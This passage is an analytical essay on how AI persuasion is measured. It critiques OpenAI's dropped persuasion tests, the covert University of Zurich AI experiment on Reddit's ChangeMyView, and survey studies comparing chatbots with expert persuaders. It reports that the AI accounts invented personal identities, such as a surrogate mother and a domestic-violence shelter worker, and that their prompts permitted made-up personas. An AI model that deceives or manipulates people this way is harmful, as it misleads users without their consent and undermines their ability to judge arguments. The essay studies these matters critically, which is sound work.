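But a bad test is a reason to look for a better one, and OpenAI's framework includes "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Persuasion seems to fit this description well, particularly as OpenAI had just announced that it was rethinking its tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentary that objected to the change, described persuasion as one of the best features of the original framework, partly because similar plans at other companies lacked it. The commentary also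 criticised defending only against threats that one can describe in detail. This is a fair concern about persuasion because its most dangerous uses may be hard to foresee.

A small part of the old category survived in long-range autonomy, a research category that covers a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including by tricking people when necessary. OpenAI removed its two lowest risk levels, including "medium", saying they had played no practical role.

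More recent cards reflect the new priorities. The capability assessments in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has seven points, on subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to misuse and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and none is about persuasion. The 80 to 90% scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

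OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, one of the risks it mentioned when it dropped the ChangeMyView test. The GPT-5.4 card includes long simulated conversations on the subject, and the GPT-6 Astra card has a separate test for users under 18. These tests measure whether a model follows OpenAI's safety policies when a user becomes attached to it. A model could pass them and still be very good at exploiting that attachment if someone bypassed its safeguards.

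## What the covert experiment on ChangeMyView showed

The University of Zurich researchers sent AI replies to the original posters, who didn't know that a program had written the replies, whereas OpenAI's evaluators had no stake in the posts they read. The most successful set of AI replies earned deltas more than six times as often as human ones. The AI accounts probably outperformed the average commenter, but the sixfold figure isn't a fair measure of the gap. Many of the AI replies also relied on life stories that the models had made up.

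### From a new post to an AI reply

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes what happened to each new post:

1. A language model with web search screened out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. A program assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how hard the post was to read.
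3. In the *personalised* condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models wrote 16 draft replies. In the *generic* condition they saw only the post, while in the personalised condition they also saw the guesses. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The *community-aligned* condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.
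5. Another model compared the drafts two at a time, and the better one went on to the next round until only one remained.
6. A researcher checked that draft for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay centred on 15 minutes.

The accounts answered 1,061 posts. The team then discarded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
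|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The comparisons between the three AI conditions are the soundest part of the study, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. They don't show that the personal profiles helped. The personalised AI led the generic one by only 1.2 percentage points, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* credited it with "the highest persuasive power". With about 160 posts in each condition, the personalised AI's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 7 points lower to 10 points higher than the generic one's.

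More surprisingly, the community-aligned model, which was trained on winning comments, earned deltas about half as often as models without that training. If posters mainly rewarded people who sounded like good members of the community, it should have done best. But this condition used one model while the others mixed three, so the training may not be the reason for the difference. In *META* (2025), the post that told users about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team also objected that using several models made the findings hard to trust.

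### The posts that disappeared

The team dropped 583 posts, 55% of the total. Some posters may have deleted their own posts, and moderators may have removed others for breaking the rules. Either way, the remaining posts probably come disproportionately from people who stayed to argue, who are also the people who give deltas.

Suppose 100 posters get an AI reply and ten of them give it a delta. If 50 of the other 90 later delete their posts, ten of the 50 remaining posts have deltas, a rate of 20%, even though only 10% of the original posters gave one. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the deletions came after the replies.

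The harshest assumption is that none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta. If the three conditions also lost posts at the same rate, each award rate has to be multiplied by 478/1,061, or about 0.451:

- Generic: 0.168 × 0.451 = 0.076
- Personalised: 0.180 × 0.451 = 0.081
- Community-aligned: 0.090 × 0.451 = 0.041

All three rates are still above the human rate of 0.027. Deletions alone could explain the generic result only if 84% of the posts had been deleted.

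The community-aligned figure is uncertain, though, because it rests on about 14 successful replies to some 350 posts. The 95% interval is roughly 2.4% to 6.5%, which includes the human rate, so on the harshest assumption there is no clear evidence that this condition persuaded more often than people did.

The calculation may be unfair to the AI because it lowers only the AI's rate. If the researchers also left deleted posts out of the human baseline, the human rate should come down too, but they don't say whether they did.

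### Whether the human baseline was a fair one

The experiment randomized which AI condition answered a post, but not whether an AI or a person answered. People chose which posts to reply to, when, and how much effort to put in. The comparison between AI and people is therefore observational, like comparing patients who chose to take a drug with patients who didn't.

Pooling all the human replies is one problem, because many people compete for the same poster's attention and a busy post adds far more human replies to the pool than a quiet one. The AI accounts usually left one comment per post, so every post had the same weight in their award rate.

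If a quiet post gets 4 direct human replies, a busy one gets 46, and each poster gives one delta, people win 2 deltas with 50 replies, a rate of 4%. A typical reply has a 1 in 4 chance of winning a delta on the quiet post and a 1 in 46 chance on the busy one. An AI that replied once to each post, and was exactly as persuasive as the typical person there, would be expected to score the average of those two chances, 13.6%, and so would look more than three times as persuasive as people.

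The researchers don't mention correcting for this. They could have avoided the problem by comparing each AI reply with the human replies to the same post.

The AI accounts also tended to reply early, which is an advantage on this forum. The Zurich team reports that its results held up after it controlled for the time between post and reply, but gives no figures. Time is also an imperfect measure of reply order, since a reply posted after 15 minutes might be the second on one post and the twentieth on another.

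How much the 16 drafts helped depends on how well the model chose between them. Suppose each draft independently had a 2.7% chance of winning a delta, the same as a human reply. A model that always chose correctly would find a winning draft for about 35% of posts, twice the rate the AI achieved. Choosing at random would leave the rate at 2.7%.

Language models seem to be much closer to guessing. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested was right about 59% of the time. If a judge like that chose between the drafts, a winning draft would get through all four rounds about 12% of the time, compared with 6% by luck. The tournament would then raise the award rate from 2.7% to about 5%, so choosing the best draft probably helped but is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Someone running a propaganda campaign could also use a tournament, so it doesn't make the test unrealistic. But the result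 describes the whole system, and a model's ordinary replies might do worse.

The people in the baseline weren't all trying equally hard, either. A direct reply on the forum can be a single clarifying question, while the AI comments were nearly always substantial. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 AI comments that the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. Their median length was 226 words, and half were between 200 and 256 words. A fairer baseline would include only human replies of similar length.

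The first step in the procedure, which screened out posts about recent events, may also have made the AI's task easier. The moderator Logan MacGregor told the podcast Community Signal that the experiment took place during an American election cycle, when many users were posting about candidates. The screening would have removed many of those posts, whose authors may have been harder to persuade than most.

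Other errors understate the AI accounts' advantage. The baseline can credit a human reply with a delta that the poster gave to somebody else further down the thread. The AI accounts were new and had few deltas, so they couldn't rely on a reputation. And as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out, the comparison assumes that no one else on the forum was using AI. If some supposedly human replies came from chatbots that were good at winning deltas, the true human rate would be lower than 2.7%.

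These errors can't be added up because most of them haven't been quantified. The lower bound of 7.6% for the generic condition accounts only for deletions. If pooling replies inflated the comparison as much as it does in the invented example, the remaining gap could disappear.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence than the ChangeMyView experiment that AI can beat people at persuasion. It compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems reliably won. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn bonuses of £1,000, so lack of effort is a much less likely explanation for the result than it is on a forum.

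Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length. This is consistent with the Zurich result, since a commenter who can write a researched 226-word reply to every post has an advantage over people replying in their spare time. But it doesn't show how large the advantage on ChangeMyView was.

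### Why 137 deltas give another award rate

According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is 7.7 deltas per 100 comments, less than half the rate in either the generic or the personalised condition.

The 7.7% is deltas divided by all comments, whereas the published rates are the share of replies on the 478 surviving posts that won a delta. The full set of comments presumably includes some on posts that later disappeared, and it may include some that hardly anyone saw. Ho reports in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned user can keep posting, but other people can't see the posts, so they can't award them a delta.

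The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has other oddities. It covers 1,515 threads, about 450 more than in the experiment's summary, and its comments come from five Reddit communities. The experimenters wrote in the summary that the experiment was "still ongoing", so some of the extra comments may have been posted later.

The larger total also helps with the problem of deleted posts. The published rates imply about 70 successful replies on the surviving posts. If each earned one delta, the other 67 deltas came from roughly 1,300 comments outside the analysis, a rate of about 5%. Some of those deltas may well have come from the discarded posts, in which case the harshest assumption is too pessimistic. But 5% is far below the 15% average on the posts the team kept, which suggests that the kept posts were unusually favourable.

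Human award rates vary just as much with the unit:

| Who | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2013 to 2015 | Deltas per comment of any kind | 1.1% |
| People, Zurich baseline | Direct replies with a delta anywhere beneath them | 2.7% |
| People, Sengupta and colleagues | Counterarguments that won a delta | 10–15% |
| AI accounts | Deltas per comment, all 1,783 comments | 7.7% |
| AI accounts | Replies that won a delta, surviving posts only | about 15% |

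The first row comes from the corpus Nabhani and colleagues used, which has 11,643 deltas and 1,017,724 comments. The average post had about 50 comments, so the same deltas come to 0.57 per post. Sengupta and colleagues describe 10–15% as typical for counterarguments, which probably reflects a more selective set of replies.

Depending on which rows one compares, the AI accounts were about 13 times as successful as people or somewhat less successful than them.

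### What the 99th percentile means

The Zurich team's percentiles depend just as much on definitions, though they look easier to interpret. The researchers calculated the award rate of everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment, then counted how many had a lower rate than the AI. "Experts" were users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

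OpenAI's scale compares one random AI reply with one random human reply. We can put the Zurich results roughly on this scale by ranking a reply that won a delta above one that didn't, and counting a tie as half a point. The AI's score is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the AI and human award rates. For the personalised condition, this is 0.5 + (0.180 − 0.027)/2, or about 58%.

The same replies rank at the 99th percentile on one definition and score 58% on the other. The 58% is low because about 80% of pairs are ties, in which both replies would win a delta or neither would. The percentile is high because few users win deltas with even a tenth of their comments. The 99th percentile is therefore not comparable to OpenAI's 80 to 90%.

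The percentiles are also sensitive to the missing posts. On the harshest assumption about those posts, the personalised condition's award rate falls to 8.1%. The community-aligned condition, at 9.0%, ranked at only the 75th percentile among experts, so the personalised condition would rank no higher than about the 75th, down from the 98th. That is well below the threshold for existential risk that the researchers thought they were approaching.

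### Arguments from invented lives

An account called amicaliantes argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother, according to The Decoder. Another said it worked at a domestic violence shelter and had seen "firsthand" how a "men vs women" narrative hurt vulnerable people, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In a discussion of immigration, a third described a Hispanic wife whose parents had come from El Salvador, and gave the year her father received an amnesty.

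Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a job, an ethnic background or a traumatic experience. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors when they checked 100 cases. If the personalised condition accounted for about a third of the comments, it can't have contained all the invented identities, although The Decoder suggests that it did.

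*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt the researchers planned to use, which barred the models from lying about "facts and real events" but told them "you are allowed to make up a persona". This distinction is strange, because when someone argues about surrogacy from their own experience, that experience is one of the facts in the argument.

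Willison, a software developer, argues that the study may not be a credible comparison of AI with people, because it may have matched AI debaters that could invent a life story against people who mostly stuck to the truth. A person equally free to lie might have earned as many deltas.

The published totals can't settle this. Take 1,000 AI comments that earn 77 deltas between them, which is about the overall rate, and suppose that 429 of them claim an invented identity:

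| | Deltas for 429 comments with an invented identity | Deltas for 571 other comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identities make no difference | 33 (8%) | 44 (8%) | 77 |
| The identities explain the whole advantage | 62 (14%) | 15 (3%) | 77 |

The same award rate could mean that the models argued better than most people on the forum. It could also mean that they only matched the human baseline when they didn't invent an identity, and that deception accounted for the awards above that baseline.

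There are reasons to doubt the second case. Nabhani and colleagues noted that earlier studies of the forum found no strong link between telling a story and winning a delta. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 74.8% of the AI comments cited an outside authority, such as a law or a research report, while other studies of the forum found that most human counterarguments made no claim to authority of any kind. The references may have persuaded people more than the stories did. But Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only how the comments were written. They didn't check whether the references were accurate or which comments won deltas, and the archive doesn't record which experimental condition produced each comment.

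Even comparing the deltas for comments with and without invented identities would not firmly establish the effect of the deception, because the models chose when to invent an identity. They may have done so more often on personal subjects, where posters could be easier or harder to persuade. A better experiment would have added a fourth condition with the same models and the same tournament, but no permission to invent anything. The difference between that condition and the generic one would have been a direct estimate of the deception's effect on persuasion.

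Invented suffering also makes the deltas harder to interpret. It is awkward to tell someone who says they were raped at 15 that their argument hasn't persuaded you. A poster might give a delta out of sympathy, which is the kind of social pressure the second view of deltas emphasises. The researchers never asked posters what they believed before or after, so there is no way to tell whether a delta reflected sympathy or a changed mind.

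The experiment does show that posters will give deltas to new accounts with no reputation, without being able to check who is behind them. This counts against the idea that deltas go mainly to familiar or high-status members.

### The complaint and the unpublished study

The project was originally about using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. In April 2024, the researchers asked a University of Zurich ethics committee to review four studies on this, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the study involving online forums "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice wasn't binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

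The moderators say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee had reviewed to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the instructions given to the model that profiled posters. These instructions falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

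The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished collecting data. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking for a public apology, a review of how the project had been approved, and a commitment that researchers would get permission from moderators before experimenting on their users. They also wanted the university to oppose publication, because they feared that a journal article would encourage others to run similar experiments.

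The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended the work. It described the risks as minimal and argued that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights". On 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

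The researchers argued that telling people about the experiment would have spoiled it, but they still needed participants' consent. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) quotes the bioethicist Samia Hurst as saying that participants have to know about potential risks "even if those risks are low".

The moderators were open to research in general. They had already let Manzoor and colleagues hide delta totals from users, and one of them told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they were happy to give researchers data and help. But they would have refused this experiment, so getting their permission would have required a different design, perhaps one in which posters agreed in advance that some replies might come from AI.

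Later reports also undermined one of the study's findings. The researchers reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities. MacGregor told Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot before he became a moderator. He suspected a foreign misinformation campaign but didn't report it. Others may have kept quiet too, because the forum's rules forbid users from publicly accusing each other of bad faith. Reddit told Research Live that it had found most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

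The study has never gone through peer review. The researchers withdrew public access to their summary, which survives because Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy. According to The Atlantic, the study's main claim will probably never be fully assessed. A partial assessment is still possible because the moderators' archive contains most of the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed list comparing them with human replies in the same threads as a priority. That would address the pooling problem, but not the posts that disappeared.

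A useful test would have been to ask posters who had given a delta whether they still held their new view after learning that a program had written the reply. A poster who had trusted the surrogate mother's account of her own pregnancy would have reason to change their mind back, unlike one persuaded by a sound argument about surrogacy law. The test would have required reaching these posters, and MacGregor said it was still unclear whether the moderators could notify everyone who had interacted with the accounts.

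## Whether before-and-after surveys measure belief change better

The Zurich team could measure persuasion only by deltas because it never asked posters to rate their views. In a before-and-after survey, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement, see an argument against it, and then rate their agreement again. Ratings can change for other reasons, so a good study also has a control group that gives both ratings without seeing the argument. The estimated effect is the average change in the group that saw the argument minus the average change in the control group.

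Before-and-after surveys are better than counting deltas for measuring how much a message changes a group's beliefs. They are much less reliable for telling whether a particular person changed their mind, which is what a delta is supposed to record.

### Two people on a scale

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each rate the statement "city buses should be free" from 0 to 100. Ana and Ben then read the reply about evening services, while Carla and Dev read something about gardening.

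| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (read the reply) | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| Ben (read the reply) | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| Carla (control) | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| Dev (control) | 57 | 57 | 0 |

The average change is −12.5 points for the people who read the reply and −2 for the control group, so the estimated effect is the difference, −10.5 points.

It isn't obvious whether Ana or Ben would give a delta. Ana moved further but still strongly supports free buses. Ben moved less but went from slightly in favour to slightly against, which Freeborn and colleagues would call a reversal. The forum's rules allow a delta for either change. Ben seems more likely to give one, because he can no longer defend the title of his post. But he was never very sure, so he may feel that little has changed, and Ana may be struck by a point she had never considered.

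The average change gives Ana more weight, while the count of flipped views in the DeepMind experiments would include only Ben. Either, both or neither of them could award a delta.

Ben's change might also be due to chance. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the control group's first and second ratings had a very high correlation of 0.94. But if ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points both times, the standard deviation of individual changes is still 30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.94)), or about 10 points, without any attempt at persuasion. A 10-point drop from one person is therefore weak evidence of persuasion. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would typically shift the difference between the group averages by only about half a point.

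Researchers usually estimate the effect with an equation:

after = *a* + *b* × before + effect × treated

Here "treated" is 1 for people who saw the argument and 0 for everyone else. The *b* term accounts for extreme ratings tending to drift back towards the middle.

People at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, which makes raw changes misleading. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in a Canadian election. Among Mark Carney supporters who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot, those who had put their chance of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points on average, while those already at 100% lowered it by 1.2. The chatbot probably didn't discourage the voters at 100%, since any random change in their answers could only be a decrease. The overall effect on supporters' stated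 chance of voting, compared with Carney supporters who talked to a chatbot on the other side, was only about half a point and not statistically significant.

### From debate votes to AI tests

The website Debate.org collected opinions from before and after debates long before AI companies took an interest in such data. Two users argued a motion, and readers voted. Each voter recorded which side they agreed with before the debate and which side they agreed with afterwards, and separately who had made the more convincing arguments. Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie turned these debates into a research corpus and found that voters' political and religious beliefs explained whom they sided with better than the debaters' language did.

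These votes have an advantage over the grades in OpenAI's test, because the voters reported their own opinions instead of guessing what would persuade a stranger. But voters filled in both answers on the same form after reading the debate, so the "before" answer relied on memory. They also chose which debates to read, and there was no control group.

Oxford-style debates avoid the memory problem by polling the audience before and after the debate. The side that gains more support wins. If support for a motion rises from 40% to 50% and opposition rises from 30% to 45% as undecided people make up their minds, the opponents win by 15 points to 10, even though more people still favour the motion. The totals don't show how many people changed their minds, since ten people switching in each direction would cancel out. The vote also decides the winner, so people can help their side by falsely claiming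 to be undecided at the start.

Anthropic applied the before-and-after method to AI in 2024, in a study that Durmus also led. People rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, read a short argument by a person or a Claude model, and rated their agreement again. As a control, some people read arguments about undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, were about as persuasive as the human ones.

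### AI against expert persuaders

A single written argument is a limited test of a chatbot's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used live conversations in their study of expert persuaders, which the UK government's AI Security Institute supported. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, produced 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal by answering three questions on a 0 to 100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. This kind of comparison, called an active control, accounts for any effect of simply having a conversation.

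| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted people's views about 1.5 times as much as the debaters did, and 2.7 times as much as members of the public did.

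This is much less than the sixfold advantage in the Zurich experiment, but the two results could be closer than they look. Suppose people give a delta only when they move at least 40 points, and that individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 0.9% of people would give a delta if the average shift were 4.7 points, and about 3.5% would if it were 12.9 points. The award rate would be nearly four times as high, although the average shift was only 2.7 times as large. The ratio of award rates is therefore a poor measure of how much more persuasive one writer is than another.

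The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers brought 43 debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' original length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

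A commenter on ChangeMyView can spend an hour on a long reply, so speed should matter less there for any single post.

Like a delta, a 13-point shift in survey ratings could come from good evidence or bad, so neither measure separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Conversations with more checkable claims moved people further, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

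The fourth experiment measured donations. People who had earned a £1 bonus talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for this charity, so they were arguing for a familiar cause. Giving away money is a more convincing sign of persuasion than moving a slider, although 21 pence is a small amount.

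### Whether people answer to please the researcher

Someone who spends 14 minutes hearing the case for a policy and then sees the same questions about it again can probably guess what the study is about. They may change their answers a little to be helpful, and this demand effect would be indistinguishable from persuasion in the results.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested how much participants help researchers in this way. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with over 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and the researchers expected more tolerance when the article stressed free speech. Knowing the hypothesis didn't make people more likely to confirm it. Even a 25-cent bonus for giving the expected answer had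 no consistent effect.

These results are reassuring about ordinary surveys, but none of the five experiments involved a persuasive conversation. Only about a third of participants who weren't told the hypothesis picked it from a list, whereas a persuader's aim is usually obvious.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's alternative explanation, that demand effects may be missing only because people barely read the questions. Mummolo and Peterson's data lend this some support, since many people couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. People who have just had a long conversation are presumably more attentive, and so better able to give the answer the researcher wants.

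de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took a more cautious approach. They deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 classic economics tasks, and used the responses to estimate how large a demand effect could be. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, this is about 4 points, or almost half of the elite debaters' 8.3-point effect.

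A bias of this kind should matter less for the AI's lead over the debaters. People who talked to the AI and people who talked to a debater had both faced someone trying to persuade them, without knowing whether it was a machine, so they had the same reason to give a helpful answer. The control group had talked about something else and had far fewer clues about which answer would be helpful. The comparison between the AI and the debaters is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of how far either moved people.

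Disguising the second survey can also reduce demand effects. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran an experiment with 811 Americans. The treated group talked to a chatbot that tried to move them towards a moderate position on aid to Ukraine. A month later, about 70% of all participants answered the same question about aid in what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions. The effect was still statistically significant.

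The size of Walter's immediate effect, a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, is harder to interpret. The control group also talked to a chatbot about Ukraine, but one instructed to leave people more confident in their existing opinions. If it succeeded, part of the difference came from the control group becoming more entrenched. A control chat about an unrelated topic, like the one in the expert study, doesn't have this problem.

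### Asking twice and paying people to listen

People may also want to seem consistent, so someone who answered 90 the first time may be reluctant to answer 70 a few minutes later. This would make persuasion look weaker than it is.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking survey respondents once with asking them twice. Across six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results, and asking twice made the estimates much more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 people and found a small bias, with asking twice shrinking the effects by about 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

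They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it roughly halved the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error. Suppose an argument really moves people by 5 points:

| | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small study, asking once | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Small study, asking twice | 4 | 1.5 | √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 |
| Very large study, asking once | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
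| Very large study, asking twice | 4 | 0.3 | √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04 |

Asking twice is clearly better in the small study, but in the very large one the bias outweighs the extra precision. If the bias shrinks every persuader's effect by the same proportion, their ranking won't change, but the true gap between the AI and the elite debaters could be closer to 6 points than 4.6. This is only a rough guide because Jordan and colleagues tested short pieces of information and changes of wording, and a long conversation may give people a better excuse for changing their answer.

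Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. Such checks improve the estimates by reducing noise from careless answers, but the remaining participants are people who will read several long messages about a policy they may not care about. ChangeMyView posters are unpaid and choose their own topics, so the forum is more realistic in this respect. Effects in surveys can differ greatly from those in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than weeks of subtle persuasion during ordinary chatbot use.

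### How long the change lasts

People who changed their ratings only to be helpful would have little reason to repeat the new answer months later. A follow-up survey therefore tests whether the change was sincere, as well as whether it lasted.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Where the study followed up with participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

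The expert study had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings, in most cases about ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
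| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. That seems right about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show that the other 11 points were sincere. People may have believed the AI's arguments and later forgotten them or heard the other side, or they may never have moved as far as their first answers suggested. The donation effect had also disappeared when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

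Deltas are even less informative about how long a belief change lasts, because they stay on the forum even if the poster no longer holds the new view a year later. Every change of mind counted in a model's award rate might have lasted only a week.

### Whether people know when their minds have changed

A before-and-after survey measures belief change by comparing two separate answers on a scale, whereas a delta depends on the poster noticing the change. People are surprisingly bad at noticing changes in their own beliefs, which weakens the argument that deltas can be trusted because nobody is better placed than the poster to notice.

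Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, studied survey questions such as whether a scandal has made someone less likely to vote for a politician. They found that people often report what they think of the politician instead of how their opinion changed. Someone who always disliked the politician may say "less likely" even if the scandal made no difference. Their later *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrected several details but left this conclusion unchanged.

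A poster on ChangeMyView could make a similar substitution, answering "Is this a good reply?" instead of the harder question, "Did this reply change my view?" They would then award deltas to good arguments that hadn't changed their view, even if they weren't trying to be polite.

Jordan and colleagues compared reported and measured changes directly. In three of their experiments, they asked people whether their support for a policy had gone up, gone down or stayed about the same since earlier in the survey. Their published counts can be rearranged to show how often a reported change matched the ratings:

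| What people reported | Answer moved in the reported direction | Answer moved, but not as reported | Answer didn't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change | 3,092 (41%) | 861 (12%) | 3,500 (47%) |
| No change | – | 3,949 (21%) | 14,891 (79%) |

Fewer than half of the reported changes matched the ratings. Half of the people whose answers had moved reported no change at all.

If deltas were this inaccurate, award rates would be close to useless as a count of changed minds. Deltas are probably more accurate, because the people in these experiments had read a few sentences about subjects like foreign aid and genetically modified food, while a ChangeMyView poster has defended a view at length and has to explain what changed. The ratings were imperfect too, since someone might move slightly without reaching the next answer on the scale, or pick a different answer by accident and then correctly report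 that their opinion was the same. So the table shows that the two methods often disagree, but not that the scale was always right.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence people's views on policy proposals, collected something closer to a private delta. After a chat of up to ten messages, participants were asked whether it had changed their views on any of the proposals, and to explain their answer in their own words. The study also measured their attitudes on those proposals. Comparing the self-reports with the measured attitudes would be an easy way to test whether having to explain makes the reports more accurate.

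### How to test the delta directly

Nobody seems to have published a study that asked ChangeMyView posters to rate their views before and after a thread. Researchers still measure success by the delta. For example, *Have You Been Convinced?* (October 2026) sorts threads into positive and negative outcomes by whether the poster awarded a delta.

The private ratings suggested earlier would be the core of a direct test, and the survey research shows how to design the rest of it:

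1. With the moderators' permission, researchers invite people to join the study just before they post. Volunteers rate the view in their title on three differently worded 0 to 100 questions.
2. The forum holds back a random half of the posts for a day. These posters rate their view again before anyone can reply, which shows how much ratings drift without any arguments.
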